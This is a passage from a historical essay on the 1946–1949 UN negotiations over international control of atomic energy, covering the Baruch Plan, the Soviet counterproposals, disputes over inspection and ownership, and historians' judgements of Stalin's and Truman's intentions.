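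The history of gas warfare partly supports both men. Italy had ratified the 1925 protocol and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935. But Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, so Gromyko could point to a ban that had largely held between those powers.

On 31 July, Andrew McNaughton of Canada said that fear of retaliation had kept states from using outlawed weapons but would not be an effective sanction against atomic ones. If he was right, the ban on gas held partly because of the stocks van Kleffens complained about. Ethiopia had no gas stocks, and Italy attacked it with gas. The Soviet draft would have abolished stocks of atomic weapons, leaving no way to answer a violator in kind. Van Kleffens also thought the destructiveness of atomic bombs would give a nation a strong incentive to use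 them first.

The 1925 protocol was therefore a precedent for only part of Article 1. It prohibited the use of gas but left states free to make and store it. Gromyko proposed to ban the possession of atomic weapons as well as their use, and possession is much harder to check because stocks can be hidden.

On 31 July Gromyko conceded that states, including Nazi Germany and its allies, had broken many conventions. But he thought it wrong to reason from such precedents when international relations were gaining a firmer foundation, and he said United Nations members should be giving treaties more weight. Hancock replied that Japan and Italy, which had been on the winning side in the First World War, had probably meant to keep the treaties they signed, but that their governments and aims had changed entirely within twenty-five years.

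### Who would discover a secret bomb

On 6 August, Hancock asked the Committee to imagine a nation secretly preparing an atomic attack. He asked how the Security Council would find out, what it would do, and how it could be sure of knowing in time. Van Kleffens pressed Gromyko on the same points.

Gromyko answered that the Charter gave the Council wide powers, up to the use of armed force, and that it could use them against any aggressor, including one with atomic weapons. His reply addressed Hancock's second question but not the other two. Van Kleffens said he was disappointed.

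A week earlier, Gromyko had said that the Americans exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace and would violate the sovereignty of states. He said that the only guarantee was a genuine desire to cooperate, and that the same was true of the United Nations.

Gromyko was right that inspection could not guarantee peace. But inspectors would be useful even if they only made a secret programme harder to hide, and the draft convention contained no substitute for them. Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico agreed with Gromyko about cooperation, but pointed out that it might be too late to punish a state once it had used atomic weapons. He wanted the world to discover and punish violations at earlier stages of production, while they were still harmless.

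In his companion paper to the convention, Gromyko put sanctions on Committee 2's agenda from the start. On 31 July he told the committee that the Security Council could also impose them and, according to the official record, offered to discuss in more detail what it might do to a violator. Some accounts nevertheless describe the Soviet plan as leaving all punishment to each state's own courts. The convention can be read that way because Article 3 provides only for national laws, and the Security Council appears only in Article 6, as the body that would approve the treaty.

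Punishment under national law could deter a scientist or manufacturer who acted without permission, but not a government that was building the bomb itself. The Security Council could act against a government unless a permanent member used its veto, but it would first have to know what the government was doing. Without inspectors, it would have depended on spies, defectors and the accusations of rival states.

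Committee 2 then suspended its meetings until the scientists had reported on whether effective control was technically possible. By December most of the Commission had settled on an answer to the Soviet draft. On 19 December Gromyko telegraphed Moscow the text of the findings that the Americans wanted in the first report (Wilson Center, 1946). According to the findings, a treaty outlawing atomic weapons was an essential part of any control system, but on its own it could neither ensure that atomic energy served only peaceful purposes nor protect states that kept the rules from those that broke them.

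### What "destruction" meant

Even if every state had been honest, the delegates would have had to decide what to do with the bombs. Ralph Harry, the Australian delegate in Committee 2, raised this problem on 31 July 1946. If the United States exploded its bombs, it would waste material that could have served peaceful purposes. Destroying only the casings and detonators would leave the essential component, which could be used in new bombs. Harry also warned that destroying the bombs without setting up controls would give states another reason to stockpile the material for their own defence.

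The component he had in mind was small. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, in a ball roughly nine centimetres across. Producing that plutonium had taken years of work and the reactors at Hanford, but a government that already had plutonium needed only explosives, electronics and a trained team to make another bomb.

Gromyko called the method of destruction a technical and secondary question, which the Committee could discuss once it had agreed that states should destroy their stocks. But the method affected whether a ban could come before controls. The United States could have exploded its bombs or broken up their casings within three months, without any international body. Using the material as fuel under international supervision would have had to wait for a supervisory body and facilities that could use the fuel.

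The dispute came back in 1947, when the majority wanted "disposal", which covered the fuel as well as the bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted "destruction". Wu recounts that the delegates never settled what "destruction" meant. Each side's usage matched its preferred sequence. The United States could destroy its bombs before any controls existed if that meant taking them out of service, but controls had to come first if it meant making the material unavailable for another bomb.

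The majority had the better technical argument, but its solution would have been slow. Nobody had built an atomic power station by 1947, so keeping the bombs until their material could fuel one might have meant keeping them for years. The United States could have handed the material to international guards much sooner, which would have met part of the Soviet complaint without leaving the plutonium unsupervised.

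### The offer of two conventions in 1948

For more than two years the Soviet government insisted that the ban come first. Its proposals of June 1947 described controls in some detail but assumed a separate convention prohibiting the weapons. As late as 16 June 1948, according to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegation told the Security Council that the Commission had had enough time at least to conclude a convention prohibiting atomic weapons, which it called the most important and urgent problem.

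That autumn, at the General Assembly in Paris, the Soviet Union changed its position. It proposed two conventions, one prohibiting atomic weapons and the other establishing international control. States would sign both together, and both would take effect at the same time.

The new offer was a real concession because Moscow gave up its demand for a ban that took effect alone. Under the 1946 draft, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise to negotiate controls later. Now it could have refused to ratify the ban until it was satisfied with the text on control.

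The United Nations' *157th plenary meeting* (1948) records the Assembly's 4 November debate on the offer. Ristić, the Yugoslav delegate, defended the Soviet proposal as "logical, simple and coherent", although Stalin had broken with the Yugoslav government that summer. Ristić accused the United States of keeping the bomb for intimidation, and said that accepting control while refusing a ban proved that a government was not seriously seeking agreement.

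But Ristić also said that the first step must be to destroy the existing weapons, stop making new ones and prohibit their use. Until that was done, he argued, nobody could have confidence in an international control agency, and even considering a system of control reversed the logical order. This was the old Soviet sequence, and it contradicted the offer he was defending. The speech would not have reassured a delegate who already doubted that Moscow meant "simultaneous" literally.

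McNaughton said Canada would vote against the Soviet proposal because it oversimplified the problem. Producing the material for a bomb was slow, complex and costly, he said, but assembling it into a bomb was relatively quick and simple, so control had to cover every stage of production. Since no such control existed yet, he argued, the proposal could not give states the security they needed.

McNaughton's argument was mainly about what the controls would contain. The majority wanted the Authority to own or manage the dangerous plants, while the Soviet Union would accept only inspection of plants that nations ran themselves. Having both conventions take effect on the same day would not satisfy the majority if they considered the controls in the second too weak. The Assembly approved the majority plan that afternoon.

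The offer also left part of the dispute about timing unsettled, because two treaties that take effect on the same day can take very different lengths of time to carry out. If both had taken effect on 1 January 1950 and the ban had kept its 1946 deadline of three months, the United States would have had no bombs by 1 April 1950. General Groves had thought that the transition to full control would take at least five years, so it would have ended in 1955 at the earliest. A lighter inspection system might have been ready sooner, but its staff could hardly have found the mines and learned how the plants worked in three months.

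The negotiators could have dealt with this by tying dates in one convention to results in the other. For example, the United States might have stopped making bombs once inspectors had entered every declared plant, and destroyed a first group of bombs once they had checked the records of past production. The 1948 offer made such a bargain easier to imagine, because both governments now accepted that the ban and the controls belonged together. But the Soviet Union did not propose such a schedule, and the majority, whose own plan also left open the date for eliminating the bombs, did not ask for one.

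The Commission took up the matter again in 1949 with the same result. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on its proceedings records that the Working Committee passed a resolution by seven votes to two, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against and Norway and Egypt abstaining. According to the United Nations record, a critic in the General Assembly late that year described the latest Soviet proposal as a treaty or convention, "or perhaps both", that prohibited atomic weapons without effective means of enforcement. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and a ban would have required it to disarm too.

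## Inspection, ownership and the end of the talks, 1947 to 1948

The argument with Moscow continued after Baruch left in January 1947, but its subject changed. On 14 February, as the Security Council discussed the Commission's first report, Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and said they came from a wish to give one country a monopoly of atomic energy production. According to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he added that such a monopoly was an illusion because no country could keep it indefinitely.

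In 1946 the delegates had argued mostly about who could veto punishment for violations, but Gromyko was now objecting to the Authority's control of the atomic industry. The Council returned the problem to the Commission in March, and in July the Commission postponed discussion of punishment indefinitely. It spent most of the year discussing what the Authority would own and what its inspectors could see.

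### What the Authority would own

The Commission adopted its second report on 11 September 1947. In it the majority turned the American proposal into detailed rules for research, mining, refining, fuel production and inspection. The rules on ownership followed uranium from the mine to the reactor:

- Ore in the ground could remain the property of its existing owner, but the Authority would own it once miners had removed it.
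- The Authority would control the refineries and the chemical and metallurgical plants that prepared the uranium for use.
- It would own all nuclear fuel, including uranium-235 and plutonium, even while a national reactor was using it.
- It would own and run every separation plant and every reactor large enough to be dangerous.

The first rule was a small concession to national feeling, since the consultants had wanted the Authority to own or lease the deposits themselves. The other rules followed the consultants' reasoning that a large reactor in the hands of anyone but the Authority should be, in the words of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, "a plain and simple danger signal".

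Even if the Authority owned every reactor in the world, it could have built most of them in the United States. The majority therefore wanted quotas to fix each country's share of the fuel stocks and dangerous plants. This would keep the strategic balance that the consultants had planned. Mining quotas would require comparable deposits in different countries to be used up at similar rates, so that no country exhausted its ore while a rival saved its own.

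But a quota on reactors also limited how much electricity a country could generate from atomic power. The German invasion had wrecked many Soviet power stations, and a government that hoped to rebuild with atomic power would have needed other countries' consent to exceed its share. The majority accepted this drawback, as the consultants had.

### Surveys, inspectors and warrants

Owning the known plants would not reveal the secret ones. The majority made 21 proposals on inspectors' rights and their limits, which filled much of the gap the consultants had left. According to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), the scheme distinguished declared activities, which a country had reported or the Authority had licensed, from clandestine ones. Inspectors would visit the declared mines, plants and stocks. To find clandestine activities, they would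 compare government reports with the results of ground and aerial surveys.

Under the majority's proposals, the Authority would fly routine surveys of areas known to contain uranium or thorium, spot surveys of other areas, and special surveys where it suspected secret work. It could also open a formal inquiry and ask a government to explain what it had found.

To search private or restricted places for secret work, inspectors would need either the country's special consent or a warrant from a court or other official. Military reservations would not be exempt, so a government could not keep inspectors out of a suspected plant by declaring the site military. But this also meant that foreign inspectors might enter bases that had nothing to do with atomic energy.

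Without the warrants, inspectors could have searched any house or factory at will, which few American voters would have accepted. But requiring a warrant might have let a government with something to hide learn of a search before it began, particularly if its own officials issued the warrant. The majority also had not agreed what to do if a country refused to honour a warrant. Refusal would have been strong evidence of a violation, but they had just postponed the question of how to respond to violations.

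### The Soviet control proposals of 11 June 1947

On 11 June 1947, three months before the second report, Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative, an International Control Commission that would work within the framework of the Security Council. It would have its own internationally recruited inspection staff, whereas his draft convention of 1946 had contained no inspectors. Inspectors would have access to mines, plants and stores. They could check stocks, weigh and analyse materials, study production as far as control required, and ask governments for reports and explanations. If they suspected a breach of the ban on atomic weapons, they could carry out a special investigation.

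Governments would keep their mines, fuel and plants. The control body could make recommendations to governments about production and stocks, and to the Security Council about violators, but it could not run a plant or order one to close. Every country could do unrestricted research for peaceful purposes.

| Subject | Majority plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and dangerous plants | The Authority owns the fuel and runs the plants | Nations own and run them |
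| Each country's share | Quotas for fuel, plants and mining | Recommendations to governments |
| Known plants | The Authority's staff work there permanently | Inspectors visit periodically |
| Secret plants | Ground and aerial surveys, with warrants for restricted places | Special investigations on suspicion |
| Weapons research | Forbidden to nations and individuals | Must comply with the ban on weapons |

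The new proposals were a considerable change from July 1946, when Gromyko had said that inspection would violate state sovereignty. They would have let foreigners enter Soviet atomic plants and measure what the plants produced.

Inspectors would have had difficulty proving that a country had diverted plutonium, because a national plant could lawfully make it and they would have had to show that some was missing. A reactor of the size the Soviet Union was then building produces very roughly 100 grams of plutonium a day, or 36 kilograms a year. If a country had ten of them and measurements of their output could be wrong by 2 per cent, more than seven kilograms a year could disappear without anyone being sure of it. The Nagasaki bomb had used about six. Measurements would have been no more accurate under the majority plan, but the people keeping the accounts would have worked for the Authority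 rather than for a government that might want to falsify them.

### Questions to Moscow and the rejection of April 1948

Other delegations had already been pressing Gromyko for details. Canada and Australia each wrote to him with questions about inspection, and on 11 August Britain sent a list of questions about the June proposals. The British asked which convention would take effect first, what "periodic" inspection meant, and whether inspectors could look for plants that a government had not declared.

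Gromyko answered on 5 September that the ban on weapons would come first. The control body would decide when to inspect according to need, not on a fixed schedule that plant managers could work around, but inspectors would not be permanently present. They would normally visit declared plants, and would go elsewhere when there were grounds for suspicion.

The last answer left the largest gap, because the Soviet proposals included no surveys that could provide grounds for suspicion. Inspectors might notice that a declared mine was shipping more ore than the declared refineries received, but a mine, refinery and reactor that were all undeclared would leave no trace in the accounts. Iraq later showed that this danger was real. Until the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites but did not find its large secret weapons programme, even though part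 of it was at the same complex as those sites.

The Commission's Committee 2 decided on 15 August, before Gromyko replied, that his proposals were not an adequate basis for further work. The Commission took them up again in another committee in early 1948. Canada, China, France and Britain gave that committee a joint statement arguing that the Soviet proposals ignored existing technical knowledge and could not produce effective control. The committee agreed with the statement on 5 April by nine votes to two.

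The majority had good reasons to think the Soviet proposals too weak, but less reason to treat them as final, given how far Gromyko had moved in a year. A natural next step would have been to ask how much evidence a special investigation required and whether a majority of the control body could order one. If Moscow had accepted a majority vote and a low standard of suspicion, its special investigations might have come close to the warrants the majority wanted.

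### The Soviet case against ownership

Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, argued against ownership before the General Assembly on 18 September 1947, a week after the second report. He said the Authority would act in the interests of its majority, "on whose benevolent attitude the Soviet Union cannot count" (Vyshinsky, 1947, *Text of Speech Delivered by A.Y. Vyshinsky at the General Assembly*). The delegates laughed, although the Soviet Union had just lost a vote in the Commission by ten to one.

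Vyshinsky relied heavily on British atomic scientists, including Rudolf Peierls, who had worked at Los Alamos. In a memorandum, they had objected to giving a control body full ownership of the means of production. As owner, the body could decide whether a country could build atomic power plants and on what terms it received the energy. They thought this was more interference in economic life than security required. They also wanted limits on inspection, and preferred a system in which nations could build their own plants but no one could accumulate dangerous material without the control body's permission.

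This evidence was awkward for both sides. Experts with no sympathy for Soviet secrecy thought ownership unnecessary. But a body that could refuse permission to accumulate plutonium would have had much more power than the one Gromyko had proposed in June, which could only make recommendations.

Vyshinsky also accused the Americans of suddenly playing down inspection in favour of ownership and licences. This was wrong, since the consultants had unanimously preferred ownership to inspection alone in March 1946. His objection to the order in which controls would be introduced was stronger. The Soviet Union wanted control to begin at every stage of production at once. He said the American sequence, which began with raw materials, would at first subject every country except the United States to control.

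In June 1948, Gromyko said that the Baruch Plan would create "a sort of international trust" in which American financial and industrial monopolies gave the orders (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). The charge about monopolies was propaganda, but the Authority would have had to hire many of the people who knew how to run atomic plants, and in 1948 the United States and its wartime partners had most of them.

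Soviet officials were still considering quotas that autumn. A draft directive of November 1948 in Stalin's archive, summarized by the Wilson Center, instructed the Soviet delegation that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons, and noted that the British and Americans disagreed. A quota limits how much fuel a country has, and so how many bombs it could make, but does not forbid making them. The United States could have kept its existing bombs while staying within a quota. The majority considered quotas useful even before all bombs were eliminated, because they would limit what any government could seize.

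### Why inspection can make a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general theory of why governments refuse inspection even when they might gain from an agreement. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could save money by agreeing not to arm further. Fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation for why they don't, though it is the usual one, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect.

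They answer that an inspector checking whether a state is keeping the agreement may also learn where its bases are, how good its weapons are and how to attack it. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

In their model, state A monitors state B. In each period B can pay a cost k to try to build new arms, and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is low if A has only its spies and higher if B admits inspectors. B will not cheat in secret if

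δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k.

S is what the two states save by having an agreement, all of which A could offer B as a reward for complying. W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms, and P is what B would receive after A had caught it cheating. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts future gains. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because its new arms become known or because A catches it earlier. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost.

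As an invented example, let S be 10, W − P be 30 and k be 1, and treat δ as 1. If B has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A needs at least an 11 per cent chance of catching it. A needs a better chance of detection when B is closer to a bomb. If B works faster and its chance of success is 20 per cent, A needs at least a 37.5 per cent chance of catching it.

The second requirement sets an upper limit on openness. As B opens up, A's prospects in a war or an arms race improve. Beyond some point, A gains more from attacking or building up its own forces than from the agreement, so B will not go that far. If, for example, A needs a 40 per cent chance of detection to trust B, but B becomes unsafe at 25 per cent, no level of inspection suits both. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was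 to cheat.

The severity of the conflict depends on what inspectors have to look for. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning the material into weapons. Production requires a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise, while a small team can turn the material into weapons quickly at almost any military base. Checking for weapons work would therefore expose many more secrets.

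Their comparison helps to answer a complaint that Dmitry Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, made to the Security Council on 22 June 1948. He said that the Americans wanted to control things instead of people's actions. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records his example, in which Chicago decides to stop slaughtering cattle. The city could simply ban slaughter and enforce the ban, but the butchers insist that it must first control the ore used to make steel for their knives.

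The example differs from atomic weapons because cattle are hard to slaughter secretly on a large scale and steel has countless other uses. People can assemble an atomic bomb out of sight, but in the 1940s uranium had few other important uses and the plants that processed it were enormous. A control system that concentrated on material would therefore have needed to search fewer places than one that looked for finished bombs.

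### Soviet plants in 1947

The Soviet Union of 1947 closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, though they do not apply it to the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union was still building its first plutonium reactor in the southern Urals and a plant to separate uranium-235 near Sverdlovsk. Its weapons laboratory was in the closed town of Sarov. Prisoners did much of the building. Each site was the only one of its kind, and the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to deter an attack on any of them.

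American officers knew little about these places. For maps of much of the Soviet Union, they still depended on aerial photographs captured from the Germans. The Authority's surveys would have produced better maps, and its inspectors would have learned which few buildings the programme depended on. American bombers could do more damage with a small stock of atomic bombs if they knew which buildings to hit. The surveys would also have shown that the Soviet Union was years from a usable arsenal, a fact its government had good reason to conceal while it was resisting American pressure in Europe.

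A state can have as much reason to hide weakness as strength. Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty opposed inspection in 1932 because it would show that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

American officials later recognized Soviet concerns about inspection. An online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes a secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the paper, the main Soviet worry was that access to territory "might yield additional target information", but Soviet leaders also objected to having a source of authority on their territory that they did not control. This political objection would have applied especially to the Authority, which was to employ people and manage factories inside the Soviet Union.

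Inspection would have exposed American technical secrets too. In 1951 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that detailed inspection of atomic research would greatly benefit the Soviet Union, although the United States would learn more about general conditions because Soviet society was so closed. But inspection would also have removed part of the Soviet Union's protection against attack. The United States did not face the same danger, because the locations of Oak Ridge and Hanford had been public since August 1945 and the Soviet Union could not have bombed them with atomic weapons in 1947.

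This evidence shows that Moscow had a defensive reason to resist, but it doesn't rule out others. A government determined to build a bomb would have refused the same inspectors, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. American officials confused them before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors largely because they might help the United States overthrow him, while Washington concluded that he was hiding weapons he no longer had. The Soviet Union, however, did have a secret weapons programme.

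### Whether ownership helped

In a finished system, ownership should have made the problem easier. The Authority's staff would have known the lawful plants because they ran them, so any other plant they found would have been a violation. A government with no fuel or plants of its own would also have taken longer to build a bomb. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that longer delay lowers λ and so reduces the monitoring needed.

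But ownership helped least with secret sites, where the conflict was worst. The Authority could not own a plant it did not know about, so it still needed the flights, the ground surveys and the right to search military bases. The survey for ore came first under the American sequence, and the Soviet government would have had to hand over its half-built plants. Foreign managers and engineers would have lived beside the plants permanently, whereas the inspectors Gromyko proposed would only have made visits.

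The timing made this worse, because information about targets is most dangerous while the other side still has bombs, and the United States was to keep its own until the controls were working. In a 1959 disarmament proposal cited by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet government explained that, until disarmament was complete, states could use what inspectors learned to harm each other's security. The proposal therefore tied the degree of inspection to the degree of disarmament, a schedule nobody had developed in 1947.

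International ownership probably made the problem worse for Moscow in 1947, though it might have helped ten years later if the United States had given up its bombs by then. The Soviet proposals would have exposed less of the country to attack, but would have given the Americans little chance of finding a secret plant.

An international staff might have reduced the danger by reporting only whether a country was keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman consider such third-party monitors one of the best solutions, provided both sides trust them. The Authority would have been such a monitor, but it would have been hard to trust it to keep secrets. Soviet spies had obtained secrets from Los Alamos despite wartime security, and an agency that recruited from many countries would have been easier for any country's spies to penetrate. In the 1990s, the United States reportedly used United Nations inspectors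 in Iraq to gather intelligence for its own purposes.

### The votes

The Commission and the Security Council voted on the majority plan several times in 1947 and 1948. The Soviet Union lost every vote on the plan's substance in which it had no veto.

| Date | Body | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 1947 | Security Council | Returns the problem to the Commission and asks for a second report | Unanimous |
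| 11 September 1947 | Commission | Adopts the second report | 10–1, with Poland abstaining |
| 5 April 1948 | Commission's Working Committee | Rejects the Soviet control proposals | 9–2 |
| 17 May 1948 | Commission | Adopts the third report | 9–2 |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | American resolution approving the majority plan | 9–2, vetoed by the Soviet Union |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Sends the three reports to the General Assembly | 9–0, with two abstentions |
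| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approves the majority plan | 40–6, with four abstentions |

The Soviet Union and Poland abstained on the first report in December 1946. On the second, the Soviet Union voted against and Poland abstained again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France and the United States among those in favour of the second report. In 1948 Ukraine, then a Soviet republic with its own seat at the United Nations, took Poland's place and voted with Moscow.

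In the third report the majority admitted that they could go no further and asked for the Commission's work to stop until the great powers had found a basis for agreement. Manuilsky told the Security Council that this would wreck the Assembly's resolutions of 1946 and leave the production of atomic weapons uncontrolled. He also attacked the technical findings the majority relied on, because no United Nations expert had been allowed inside a plant that made atomic weapons. This criticism was fair, though it also applied to Soviet plants.

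The veto on 22 June blocked only a statement of approval. The Commission had never completed a treaty for the Soviet Union to reject. The Security Council then adopted *52 (1948). Resolution of 22 June 1948*, which sent the reports to the General Assembly, where the veto did not apply. The Soviet Union and Ukraine abstained.

In November the Assembly approved the majority's findings as the necessary basis for effective control, but it could not oblige any state to accept them. The six votes against came from the Soviet Union and the governments closest to it, and the plan was pointless without them. The Assembly still told the Commission to resume work, and it asked the five permanent members and Canada to consult privately.

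The resumed talks produced nothing, and on 29 July 1949 the Commission decided that further debate was useless until those six governments found common ground. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August without announcing it. On 16 September the Security Council discussed a Canadian proposal on handling the Commission's letter reporting the deadlock. The UN Security Council's *446th and 447th Meetings* (1949) record that Manuilsky asked why the Soviet Union should not want international control to enforce the ban it had itself proposed. Truman announced the Soviet test a week later. In October the six governments reported that they still disagreed on fundamentals, and according to Wu the discussions stopped in November.

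## Could either government have accepted an agreement?

Historians disagree about whether either government wanted a treaty. One explanation is that Stalin would have built his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Another blames Washington for offering terms that it expected Moscow to refuse, or that required few American concessions. In his 1974 article *The Quest for Security*, Barton Bernstein took a position between these two, concluding that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required.

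### Stalin's commitment to a Soviet bomb

Stalin had ordered his bomb programme ten months before Baruch spoke. The historian David Holloway said in an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. An American promise to give up the bomb in several years' time would have done little to reassure a government that believed this.

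Drawing on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, Zaidi and Dafoe judge that Stalin was fully committed to the bomb after August 1945 and did not seem to fear its effects or an arms race. He thought he could catch up with the Americans or compensate in other ways, such as with larger conventional forces. International control therefore had little to offer him, since its main benefit was preventing an arms race. Craig and Radchenko also believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept the Soviet draft convention, and that the Soviets proposed it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

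Dmitrii Skobeltsyn's letter of October 1946, which the Soviet foreign ministry's journal printed in 1991, is weak evidence that anyone in Moscow wanted an agreement. It criticized the Soviet delegation's "passive defense", but Skobeltsyn was advising on how to argue. He was unlikely to be proposing that the Soviet Union give up the bomb, since one of the two men he wrote to was Beria, who was in charge of building it. Skobeltsyn also distrusted international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he noted in 1946 that any controlling organization would in reality probably be American.

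The letter may still have had some effect. Stalin publicly endorsed strict international control sixteen days later, and Holloway, in his introduction to the Wilson Center's collection of cables, presumes that the two were connected.

Forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". His son Anatoly published the remark in 2009. Gromyko's opinion carries weight because he negotiated on Stalin's behalf, but he was a delegate carrying out instructions. Wu thinks the Soviet negotiators may not even have known how far the bomb project had got.

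Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. This does not show whether Stalin wanted a bomb in any case or only because he was sure the Americans would keep theirs. An American offer to give up its atomic weapons could have changed his mind only in the second case, and only if he had believed it.

The Soviet proposals do not show whether Stalin could have accepted an agreement. He offered to ban atomic weapons in 1946, and over the next two years he accepted more and more inspection. If the Americans had agreed to the ban, he would have had to stop short of a finished bomb or break the treaty. But he could be fairly confident that they would refuse, so he risked little by making the offer, and no American government ever accepted it.

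His reasons for waiting also grew stronger as the talks went on. In early 1946 Soviet scientists were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. They started the reactor in Moscow on 25 December, five days before the Commission voted on its first report.

### What the Soviet archives cover

The evidence about Stalin is thinner than some of these verdicts suggest. Holloway notes in *Sources for Stalin and the Bomb* that during the Cold War Western scholars published extensively on Soviet nuclear policy, but they had very little access to Soviet government papers. Historians have since been able to study Stalin's letters and cables to his ministers. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* covers his foreign policy correspondence with Molotov and other leaders from September 1945 to December 1946.

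The most recent addition to the sources is a set of cables that Radchenko obtained from Stalin's personal archive and the Wilson Center introduced in 2020. Most of them concern the last three months of 1946, when Stalin and Molotov were discussing the wording of their proposals. Stalin had already rejected the American plan by then, so historians can learn little from them about how he reached that decision in the summer.

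They do include one sign of American interest in a direct approach. On 20 November Vladimir Dekanozov, the deputy foreign minister, told Stalin that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, had indicated that Truman was interested in the control of atomic energy. Smith wanted to see Stalin when Stalin returned from the Black Sea resort of Sochi. An ambassador's polite remark is weak evidence of a new American policy, and Baruch was already preparing for his vote in New York.

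Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States partly because historians have written much less about Soviet policy. This imbalance can make the Americans look more cynical than the Soviets, because anyone can now read what Groves and Hancock said privately about the negotiations, but there is no comparable record of what Beria said to Stalin.

### Whether Washington wanted a refusal

The harshest view of Baruch, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), is that he designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They suggest more ordinary motives, drawing mainly on Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and wanted a plan of his own. He may also have wanted to reduce the risk to the United States if the plan failed, and to keep a place for private companies in the atomic industry.

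Baruch was willing to concede little, according to historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, including Herken and Maddock. He and his advisers believed their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. If Moscow refused it, they preferred no agreement, because they expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades.

The State Department's notes of the meeting between Baruch's team and American officers on 22 August 1946 support this second, milder charge. Hancock told the officers that the delegation had "no intention whatever" of compromising the plan's basic principles, which he called the minimum for a workable system. When Gromyko accused the Americans of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Hancock had avoided the word "compromise" in his reply because he did not want to fall into Gromyko's trap or imply that the Americans would give way. He would accommodate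 other delegations only on points the plan had not yet covered. Baruch said he would be interested in another plan only if it was stronger than his own.

Groves was already considering what would happen if the talks failed. He wanted the world to see that the Americans had worked out a reasonable plan openly and patiently and had given Russia every chance to accept it. He thought this essential whether or not the Americans expected the Russians to agree. If the Russians refused, the United States could be sure of support for any action it found necessary. He particularly wanted the support of American scientists, many of whom had campaigned for international control.

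Eberstadt objected to preparing an alternative plan for use after a Soviet refusal. He feared that many people would think the Americans had purposely begun with an unacceptable plan and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. He was speaking in private to colleagues who would have known whether this was true, and he treated it as a false impression to avoid. His remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole delegation had designed the plan to fail.

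The notes are good evidence that Baruch's team would not bargain over the main points and was preparing to blame Moscow, but not that it wanted Moscow to refuse. A government that wanted an agreement might also plan for failure. But an official who expects to benefit from a refusal has less reason to work hard to prevent one.

Truman's commitment seems to have faded early. Zaidi and Dafoe think he was attracted to international control at the beginning of 1946 but lost interest by the middle of the year, when he became convinced that concessions could not stop an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. They think his administration then continued the talks only for propaganda. This last claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, because in October Acheson was still willing to delay the vote for further study.

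When Baruch resigned in January 1947, Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". This was the kind of public support Groves had hoped for. But the ten governments had much less to lose than the Soviet Union. Most had no atomic programme to give up, and the Americans expected to punish the Soviet Union, not them.

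### If Stalin had said yes

Soviet acceptance of the plan would have caused problems in Washington. Bechhoefer, whose history Wu quotes, thought the United States had demobilized so far by January 1947 that acceptance would have left the country "naked". He suggested that this might explain why the Americans never described the plan's later stages in detail, though he did not explicitly question their sincerity.

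The danger would not have been immediate, because Groves estimated that the United States would keep bombs for at least five years after the stages began. It could have used that time to rebuild its army, but Congress would have had to pay for more troops when voters had just demanded that the government bring troops home. The Senate would also have had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority.

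American planners may have thought they were giving up more than they had. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that assumed the air force could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. The government kept the true number so secret that even Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small it was. Seven bombs would hardly have stopped the Soviet armies in Europe, but officials who did not know the number could not take this into account when judging what the bombs were worth in a negotiation.

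### How long the monopoly would last

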